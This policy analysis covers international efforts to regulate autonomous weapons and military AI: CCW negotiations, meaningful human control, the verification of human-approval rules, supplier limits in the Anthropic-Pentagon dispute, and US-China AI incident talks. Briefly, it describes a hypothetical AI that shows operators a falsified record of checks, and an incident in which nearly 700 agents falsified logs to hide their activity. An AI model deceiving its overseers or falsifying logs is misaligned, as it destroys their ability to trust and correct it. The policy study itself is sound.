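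Predictability here mainly concerns the effects of an attack. A commander must be able to anticipate what the weapon will hit and keep the harm within legal limits. A drone that hunts warships for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea might pass this test, but the same drone might fail if it circled a busy port for a day, because nobody could foresee everything that would sail past.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or ones whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon attack. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The rule depends on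 what triggers the weapon, so it would still allow a weapon that recognises tanks, even though it kills their crews.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and a sensor may not detect the difference. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire them. These are strong reasons to restrict such weapons, but armies would give up more than they did when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers, because attacking enemy soldiers is a large part of what they do.

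The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while they serve a military purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still had the bus on its target list would kill the passengers. A Phalanx firing at missiles would satisfy both of the ICRC's clauses, so careful rules can undo much of the harm of a broad definition.

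The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, adds that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, even by learning as it operates. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

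### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Afterwards, In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The report defines these weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that armies obey that law. It also lists ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

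Earlier drafts had gone further. The December 2025 text said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch deleted this paragraph on 3 September. He explained to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

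Further cuts came in the last two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- references to ethics
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- references to bodies of international law other than the law of war

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

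The surviving text does little more than bar states from using autonomous weapons illegally. The ICRC had warned in August that without its two extra clauses the text would merely restate existing law, but the clauses were not added. Some governments could accept the report because it added so little to existing law. Türkiye put on record that the text created no new obligations, and Russia still saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

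Even so, the group had agreed on what it was discussing, and any stronger rule would need that agreement. The report also kept legal reviews of weapons and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects. But each state would carry out its own reviews, and the text is weaker on weapons that nobody has used yet because it lacks the references to design and development and the paragraph on making and stockpiling.

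### What the November conference decided

By then 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

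The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. The conference ended in the early morning of 21 November and gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument and then recommend its legal form. The instrument might become a binding protocol or remain a set of voluntary guidelines.

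The conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said that some delegations objected to using "negotiate" in the group's mandate, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. As a compromise, the parties told the group to "elaborate by consensus", in the words of Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian.

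The group's mandate after the previous review conference, in 2021, was also to "elaborate, by consensus", and it disappointed treaty supporters. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, in Arms Control Today, reports experts saying that this mandate did not allow substantive work on binding rules. The new mandate is stronger because it requires the group to elaborate an instrument, rather than only "possible measures", and to address the question of legal form by a fixed date. The group can still fail, since a single government can block a recommendation just as easily as a treaty.

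Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed taking five years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws partly on The Guardian. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. The Guardian put France in the same group, but Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes a French proposal to combine binding and non-binding rules.

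China's position is the hardest to determine. It abstained in October, then indicated in November, according to The Guardian, that it supported a new protocol or was open to one. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls China's position strategically ambiguous and cites a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, some of them for AI that can identify and strike targets. As long as Russia was certain to block a protocol, China could support one with little risk of being bound by it, so China's vote would be better evidence of its intentions if Russia stopped objecting.

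### An officer with twenty targets

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require *meaningful human control*, but the phrase is disputed. Suppose, for example, that a program studies video from several drones and shows an officer a list of twenty vehicles that it classifies as military. The vehicles will reach a town in one minute, so the officer has an average of three seconds to consider each one. The officer can approve the whole list, remove individual vehicles from it or reject it entirely.

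This system may not count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, because although the program found and chose the vehicles, a person intervened before the attack. A company's policy can have the same gap. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and engage targets with no human involvement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Read literally, that restriction would not rule out a system in which a person taps "approve" before an attack.

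If meaningful control requires only a person's consent to each attack, the officer has that control. Türkiye's reading of the September text requires even less. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could act autonomously within limits a person had already authorised. On that view, the drones might not need the officer's approval if a commander had authorised attacks on military vehicles along that road. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch had raised this issue in 2025, when he asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

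On a stricter reading, which considers what the officer knew, decided and could have stopped, the officer has a veto but very little control. The officer knows only what the program's labels and a few small pictures show. Three seconds is less than half the time the West Point cadets had to judge a single aircraft, and bad advice still led some of them to give up a correct answer. The officer can reject the list, but has no time to discover that one of the trucks is carrying refugees.

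The looser reading has some justification. Three seconds per vehicle might be enough if the officer's staff had watched the road for a week and knew that only soldiers used it, while a full minute might be too short if nobody had seen the road before. Control depends on preparation as well as on the final decision, which is why the Geneva drafts used the term "context-appropriate" judgement and control. But the phrase lets each government decide what its own context requires. Russia wants this, and told the preparatory committee that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

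A more exact rule might read as follows.

- No party shall attack a target that software has chosen unless a person has examined evidence about it other than the software's verdict.
- That person shall have the time and authority to reject one target without rejecting the others.
- No officer shall approve more than a stated number of targets in an hour.

The last line is crude, but it would be much harder to reinterpret than "meaningful". If the limit were twenty targets an hour, an officer would have three minutes for each. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, according to Antena 3. Reviewing that many would take fifty hours of work, so if they came up evenly through the day, about two officers would have to be on duty at any time. Allowing fifteen minutes for each target would require ten or eleven. A large army therefore would not have to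 approve targets in seconds just because there were so many.

Armies would want urgent cases exempted from any rule requiring human approval. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and an incoming missile may leave no time for approval. An exception for shooting down missiles is easy to write because a missile is military by nature. An exception for "urgent" targets would be dangerous because an officer could call almost any target urgent.

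### The Trump–Xi understanding

In Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates at the Geneva conference were still arguing, Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the understanding. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

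VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Bessent's remarks are therefore the fullest account of it, and they describe very different limits.

| Case | Human involvement in "any military decisions" | Human involvement in launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at a missile by itself | Forbidden, if its software counts as AI | Allowed |
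| A drone finds and kills one soldier by itself | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Software chooses 1,000 targets in a war that a president ordered | Forbidden, unless people take part in each decision | Allowed |
| An AI system starts a bombing campaign by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad version would ban defences that both navies might want. The narrow version would ban almost nothing that armies now do, because a person orders every large operation. It also covers only the launch of an operation, so a machine could choose every target once a president had given the order. Perhaps Trump and Xi meant that every decision needs some human involvement and major ones need more. That reading would reconcile Bessent's sentences, but each government would still have to guess whether the other shared it.

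"Major" could refer to the size of an operation, the number of people it might kill, or the importance of the target. Size is the easiest to measure, but a single drone that killed a head of state could start a war. A better test might be who has the authority to order the operation. Armed forces already reserve some decisions for senior commanders or political leaders, and a rule could bar machines from making them. Each country writes its own list of these decisions, though, and would have to show at least part of it to its rival.

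"Involved" is just as open. It covers the officer with twenty targets and, arguably, an engineer who set up the software a month earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. The two governments could usefully work through such scenarios in their AI dialogue, because they would discover where their readings differ.

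The understanding also covers different things from the Geneva text. The Geneva definition concerns weapons that perform a certain function, even if they contain no AI, so a sea mine without AI could fall under that definition alone. Bessent was describing a rule about AI, whatever it does. A program that recommends when to attack would fall only under the broad version of that rule.

### Software that recommends targets

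AI targeting systems may play a part in more deaths than fully autonomous weapons do. Israel and the United States have used them for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover those strikes if officers approved them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system cannot work without machine learning or other AI methods that bring particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, the AI contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

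This test excludes older weapons such as mines and the Harpy, whose simple tracking behaves predictably. It covers the American targeting project Maven, the Israeli system Lavender, and drones that can switch between asking for permission and attacking by themselves. The paper's example of the danger is a model trained to recognise vehicles in forests that misidentifies them in a desert, while commanders defer to its advice.

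The word "contributes" is too broad. A program that labels a vehicle as a missile launcher contributes to a decision to attack it, but so might one that translates an intercepted phone call, sharpens a satellite picture or forecasts the weather over the target. Advice also lacks the clear end point that an autonomous weapon has when it attacks, and it can pass through several offices before anyone acts on it.

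A broad criterion does little harm if the systems it covers only have to undergo more testing, which is what Simmons-Edler and colleagues want, but it would be unworkable as a ban. Negotiators could narrow it by regulating the output instead of the software, for example by covering any system that lists named people or particular places to attack. An army could avoid that rule by having the program rank "areas of interest", but its officers would then have to choose more of the targets themselves, which is partly the aim.

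A ban might also lead to more deaths. Russia told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and the same argument applies to software that advises on targets, since good software may detect a school that a tired analyst has missed. But an increase in the number of strikes can outweigh the gain in accuracy. If software halves the share of strikes that are mistaken and lets an army carry out ten times as many, the army makes five times as many mistakes. A limit on the number of strikes each officer may approve would address that risk without requiring a definition of the software.

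### Cyberattacks run by AI

An AI agent can break into one computer, explore it, and decide which computer to attack next. It selects and engages targets in much the same sense as a drone, so extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it might seem natural.

These terms do not transfer well to cyberattacks. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the September definition, but most cyberattacks do not kill anyone directly. Even "target" is unclear, since it could mean a country's power grid, one company's network or a single password. If a person had to approve each target, approving the whole grid would give the agent almost complete freedom, while having to approve every password would make it useless. Ordinary computer worms also spread without anyone choosing each victim, so a definition based on function would cover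 old and simple software here too.

The start of an attack is hard to identify as well. An agent that maps a rival's network may be spying, preparing sabotage or checking where an earlier intrusion came from. Its actions could be the same in all three cases until it deletes or disables something. A drone on patrol also watches before it attacks, but its owner has to arm it before it can attack.

As with nuclear command, a rule could instead forbid every cyberattack on particular targets, such as hospitals and power stations, whether an officer or an AI agent chose them. Such a rule would limit cyberattacks in general, which states already discuss in a separate UN process and have agreed to keep discussing in a permanent forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Negotiators who want a rule specifically about AI could limit how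 far an agent may go without new permission, for instance by confining it to a network that a person has named. That would resemble the Geneva draft's limits on a weapon's area and duration, although a network's boundaries are much harder to see than a valley's.

### How definitions by function age

A definition based on what a weapon does stays current longer than a compute threshold. The phrase "select and engage" described the Phalanx in 1980 and will also describe weapons that run on forms of AI not yet invented.

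The definition may become too broad, however. Makers can increasingly use software to add autonomy to a drone that a person used to steer. Because the Geneva text covers whatever a system "is capable of", most armed drones could eventually fall within it, even those that always wait for permission. The definition would then no longer distinguish a worrying class of weapon, and any limits would have to come from the rules about how armies use them. A definition based on purpose would have avoided this, but governments could have evaded it by declaring a harmless purpose.

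The human role can shrink without disappearing. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of steering each one, while manufacturers expect people to keep the decision to strike. If an operator goes from steering one drone to approving the attacks of fifty, the legal category may stay the same even though the operator knows almost nothing about each target. A rule based on the number of approvals per hour would capture this change, which a rule requiring only that a person take part would miss.

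Software updates create a similar difficulty, because a government might test a weapon thoroughly and then retrain the model inside it. The December 2025 draft called for a new legal review whenever a modification significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The proposal is sensible, but each state would decide for itself which changes were significant, and developers cannot always predict how retraining will change a model's behaviour.

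The Geneva approach also barely addresses the risk of war between major powers. Its purpose is to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, so it favours weapons that attack only military objects in places without civilians. An autonomous submarine that hunted warships far from any shipping lane could meet every condition the ICRC proposes and still start a war by sinking a Chinese or American destroyer during a crisis. A rule to prevent this would have to restrict where states send such weapons in peacetime, or require human approval for any attack on another major power's forces.

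## Could limits on use be checked, and would they hold in war?

Suppose two countries promise never to let a drone attack a vehicle unless a person has approved that target. One country builds two drones with the same body, camera, radio, computer chip and explosive. Both run software that recognises military vehicles, and their instructions differ in one condition.

- **Drone A:** attack if the software recognises a target and an operator has approved it.
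- **Drone B:** attack if the software recognises a target.

An inspector could take apart two drones, one that complies with a limit on use and one that breaks it, and find identical parts. Even if the inspector read the software and found only compliant drones in a warehouse, soldiers could load different software the next day. Some drones can also operate either way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to hit, switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission.

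Nuclear inspectors solved a seemingly similar problem. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, a kind of measurement that experts from both sides could check. AI has no equivalent, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

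### What an inspector could learn

Armies keep records of how their weapons work. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), US policy requires a legal review, rigorous software and hardware testing, realistic trials and crew training before an autonomous weapon enters service. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time its commanders intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. An inspector could ask for the records of all this and the logs of later missions.

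| Evidence | What it could show | Why it might mislead | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Whether the drone can recognise targets by itself and receive an approval | A radio does not prove that the drone waits for approval | Its sensors and its resistance to jamming |
| Software | The exact conditions for an attack | The army can replace it | How to fool its target recognition |
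| Test records | Whether the army has tried attacks without approval | The army can leave tests out | Where the weapon fails |
| Mission logs | Who approved each attack, and how quickly | The army can edit or withhold them | Tactics, losses and reaction times |
| Crew training | Whether crews practise rejecting targets | Crews need little training to turn approval off | How many crews there are and how they fight |

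Inspecting hardware can conclusively check limits on use only in extreme cases. A drone with no radio receiver cannot receive approval after launch, and a drone with a very weak chip cannot recognise targets. But an army can upgrade the second kind cheaply. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports that Ukrainian companies make guidance units that fit many types of drone. With one of them, the TFL-1, an operator selects a target and the unit can complete the attack even if the connection fails.

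Mission logs are the best evidence of what people did. If one officer had approved two hundred targets in ten minutes, an inspector would know the officer had barely examined them. But an enemy who saw the same log would learn which targets the army values and how fast it reacts to new ones. Test records are just as sensitive, since an enemy who read that a drone mistakes lorries for tanks in snow would know how to defeat it.

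Logs that an AI system writes about itself are weaker evidence. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators a perfect record of security checks with an ally, while its AI model recommends a strike regardless of the ally's answers. No one has reported this in a real weapon, but an inspector would want the record to come from a separate device.

### Ways to make the promise checkable

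**Recorded approvals** would make logs harder to fake. A speaker at a 2024 Red Cross conference called for better ways to trace military decisions that involve autonomy (*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, 2024). Each operator could be given a cryptographic key to sign approvals with a digital signature that is very hard to forge. A drone's fuse would arm only after receiving a signed approval for its target. After a disputed attack, investigators could examine the signature without seeing the army's other records.

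A signature proves that somebody's key approved the target, but not that a person looked at it, because an army could give the keys to a computer that approves everything. The fuse also contains software, which inspectors would have to check.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues mainly propose **shared testing standards**. A voluntary group of states would agree on how reliably a weapon must identify targets, including in places unlike those where its makers trained it. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. A standing forum would revise the standards as the technology changed, which would be difficult under a fixed treaty.

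Such tests could prevent many accidents, and armies have their own reason to take part because they want weapons that work. But drones A and B would get the same score for recognising vehicles, and a rival would have only the government's word that the tests took place. Retraining creates a further gap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for new reviews after "substantial" updates without defining the word.

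**Continuous monitoring** would directly address the problem of updates. Lamberth and Scharre describe devices on each weapon that would alert inspectors whenever the software changed. They warn that if an army installed a harmless improvement just before a war, its rival might take the alert as proof of cheating. Alternatively, manufacturers could put the approval rule in a chip that nobody can rewrite. This would prevent quick software changes, but an army could still replace the chip, and mistakes in the permanent code would be hard to fix.

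Checking **limits on visible features**, such as range, payload and numbers, doesn't require reading software. A cap on large armed drones could work because they need airfields or ships, which satellites can see. Small drones are much harder to count, and one carrying a kilogram of explosive can kill. Like a ban on all small armed drones, limits on visible features would take away some drones that people fully control.

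Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating visible behaviour as well. States could agree on how close an uncrewed warship may come to another country's ship and how it must signal before using force. The other ship's crew would see any violation, whatever software caused it. Such rules would help prevent an autonomous vessel from starting a war, but they would not reveal whether a person approved an attack on land.

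### Why armies would be tempted

Jamming creates the strongest pressure against human approval. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and enemy jammers cut the connection to 70 of them before they arrive. At most 30 can hit their targets if every drone needs its operator until the last second, but up to 100 can if the drones can finish the attack alone. An army that kept requiring human approval might need more than three times as many drones for the same result.

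Speed adds to the pressure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act faster than a commander can intervene. An army with few soldiers also has a reason to let one operator supervise many drones.

Armies may also drop a rule because they suspect that the enemy already has. In a simple model, an army drops human approval when:

p × L > (1 − p) × R

Here p is the chance that the enemy has already broken the rule, L is what the army loses by holding back alone, and R is its net loss from breaking the rule first. If L is twice R, the army will break the rule once it thinks p is above one-third, even though both armies might prefer that neither broke it.

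Without good inspections, it is hard to keep each side from suspecting that the other is breaking the limits. People under attack can't tell whether a drone chose its target itself or lost its signal and finished an attack that a human had approved.

### What has happened in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, people still choose most targets, but they often lose control of the drone before it hits. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian regiment, described this to Business Insider in an interview relayed by the Ukrainian agency UNIAN. Many drones have a "target lock", which keeps tracking the target the operator marked if the signal fails. The signal can fail even without jamming, because a steep dive can turn a drone's antenna away from its satellite. Zhluktenko said all the systems now in battle keep a human in the loop to a considerable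 extent.

With a target lock, a person still approves the target but cannot cancel the attack after the connection fails, even if a school bus stops beside the marked lorry. A weapon with this feature would comply with a rule that a person must choose each target, but not with a rule that a person must be able to stop the attack at any moment.

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. It said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. People had chosen the bases and the type of target in advance, but nobody approved the final attack by those drones.

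An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes giving the drone a larger role. The operator guides it to an area, and if the connection fails, the drone searches for and identifies a target on its own. But the expert doesn't expect operators to disappear soon, because a drone that makes an error during a 200-kilometre flight could threaten its own side or civilians.

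In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of an American-funded broadcaster, ran a headline quoting the words "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator." Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Russia's widely used Lancet drone reportedly has autonomous targeting. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

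The evidence is uneven, since much of it comes from soldiers, officials and manufacturers who may want to advertise a weapon or reassure the public about it. Nobody has published the share of attacks in which a person approved the exact target. These sources do agree that jamming is a main reason for letting software control the last part of an attack. Their accounts provide little evidence about whether a treaty would restrain either army, because neither has accepted a specific ban on such weapons.

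There is less public evidence about human approval in the war against Iran. The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement how long those people spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

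### Can a supplier enforce the limit?

Companies that make military AI could in principle enforce limits that rival governments cannot. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this in 2026. According to Anthropic's account in court, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that the company's Claude models be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

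On 26 February, Amodei (2026) defended both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He said today's models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also said AI could combine harmless-looking records that the government buys legally into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that no company could dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Pentagon lawyers later argued that the restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

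The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon later labeled the company a "supply chain risk". But the armed forces could not replace Claude immediately. In March the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had made sure it had several providers after learning that one "didn't really want to work with us", according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). One of the seven contracts reportedly requires human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously,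 so the Pentagon does accept some conditions.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists autonomous weapons among the company's red lines. The contract forbids OpenAI's AI from directing them independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that Pentagon policy relies on testing, training and design instead of requiring direct control over every use of lethal force. With this wording, the clause may forbid much less than the red line suggests. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government cannot weaken the limit by changing them later.

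OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the clause. The company provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own software to detect forbidden uses, and involves employees with security clearances. A drone cut off by jamming could not use a cloud model, but the model could still have helped to write the drone's targeting software or produce its target list. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but that would not undo an attack. A company that hands over a model's weights has even less power to limit how the model is used.

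Outsiders can barely find out what is in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then told the publication to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A foreign government would have even less chance of learning which limits apply.

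Courts have divided over the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic. On 27 August a judge in California found the action "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

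By that reasoning, the better a supplier can stop a forbidden use, the more reason the armed forces have to see it as a risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

Anthropic kept its two limits despite serious consequences, but they applied only to its own models, so the Pentagon could still buy AI without them elsewhere. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would prevent this, and the companies could then act as a check within the state. A rival would still have to trust both the companies and the government that pays them.

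### When rules work without inspections

Much of the law of war has no inspectors. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists duties that already apply to AI weapons, such as telling soldiers from civilians and reviewing each new weapon before using it. An army can put a rule on human approval into its orders, train officers to follow it and punish those who don't. This works best when commanders want the rule obeyed, and they often have reason to, since an unsupervised drone may attack their own troops. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should also want its enemies to keep humans in control, because an enemy's fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous.

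Reputation can also restrain a government that depends on allies, voters or skilled engineers. But it works only if somebody finds out about a violation, which requires journalists, courts and whistleblowers with access to evidence. A government that can keep evidence from all of them faces less pressure.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that unverified limits would provide much security. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have failed for decades to agree on formal verification, partly because most of the research also has peaceful uses. Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful. They note that the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions have succeeded without formal inspections, although members must be open about destroying their stocks. Members could not show compliance with a rule on human approval in this way, because there would be no stockpile to destroy.

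Once a war starts, compliance depends mainly on reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the law of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Treaties helped enemies agree on what restraint meant, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democratic institutions sometimes made a country slower to abandon a treaty its enemy had broken, but Morrow still concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

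Reciprocity could restrain two armies with similar drones, because each has something to fear from the other, but not an army whose enemy has no such drones. Each side must also be able to recognise a violation, and the main weakness of a rule requiring human approval is that violations are hard to recognise. Instead of relying on inspections, armies at war can examine the software of enemy drones that crash without exploding. A captured drone with no approval step would be strong evidence of a violation. If the drone could operate with or without approval, its captors would still have to work out which mode its crew had used.

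The rule also has to leave armies little to gain by cheating. In the example of the 100 drones, if a person had to control each drone until impact, 70 would be lost to jamming. If the rule instead required a person to choose each target but let the drone finish the attack alone, all 100 could still reach their targets. Cheating would then help mainly against targets that nobody had seen before the connection failed. Armies would be more likely to follow this weaker rule, but it would give less protection to civilians who came near a target after the signal was lost.

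## Must an agreement choose one scope?

States can combine several kinds of limit in a single treaty or sign separate agreements one after another. But each limit could take years to negotiate and uses up some political support at home, so people disagree about which should come first.

### Three plans

The most cautious plan starts with nuclear systems and widens from there. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on nuclear issues than elsewhere, and Jiang's proposals suggest how a nuclear deal could expand, first to civilian infrastructure and then, through a shared definition of human control, to drones. A volume from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, supports small steps more generally, arguing that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic while trust is so low and that practical cooperation could rebuild some trust.

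A second plan pairs firm limits on a few uses with openness about AI development. Two countries might ban autonomous attacks on satellites, for example, and tell each other about their largest training runs without capping them. Different people favour different parts of the plan. The ICRC has drafted limits on weapons, while Daley has worked out what declaring training runs would involve. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The plan's weakness is that openness does not slow development, and a government that learns its rival is training a much larger model may respond by training one too.

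Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would limit general development first, because they think narrow rules cannot keep up with an AI race. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, for example, began in 2014, and the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to finish an instrument. If training efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, developers will by then need about a thirty-sixth of today's compute to train an equally capable model.

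A limit on general development needs inspection tools that engineers are still building, so a government that insisted on signing one first might sign nothing for years. It could still start preparing for the limit early. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged American officials to bring up the pacing of AI development at the September talks with China. It argued that key groups might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility.

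### What the United States and China set up in September

Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two men held the first session during that week's trade consultations. On 25 September, as the visit ended, the White House announced the dialogue and a separate communication channel for incidents.

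ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The leaders sounded further apart. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control".

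Neither government has explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement by mid-November on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

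Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Even a company that wanted to comply might not know what to report. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

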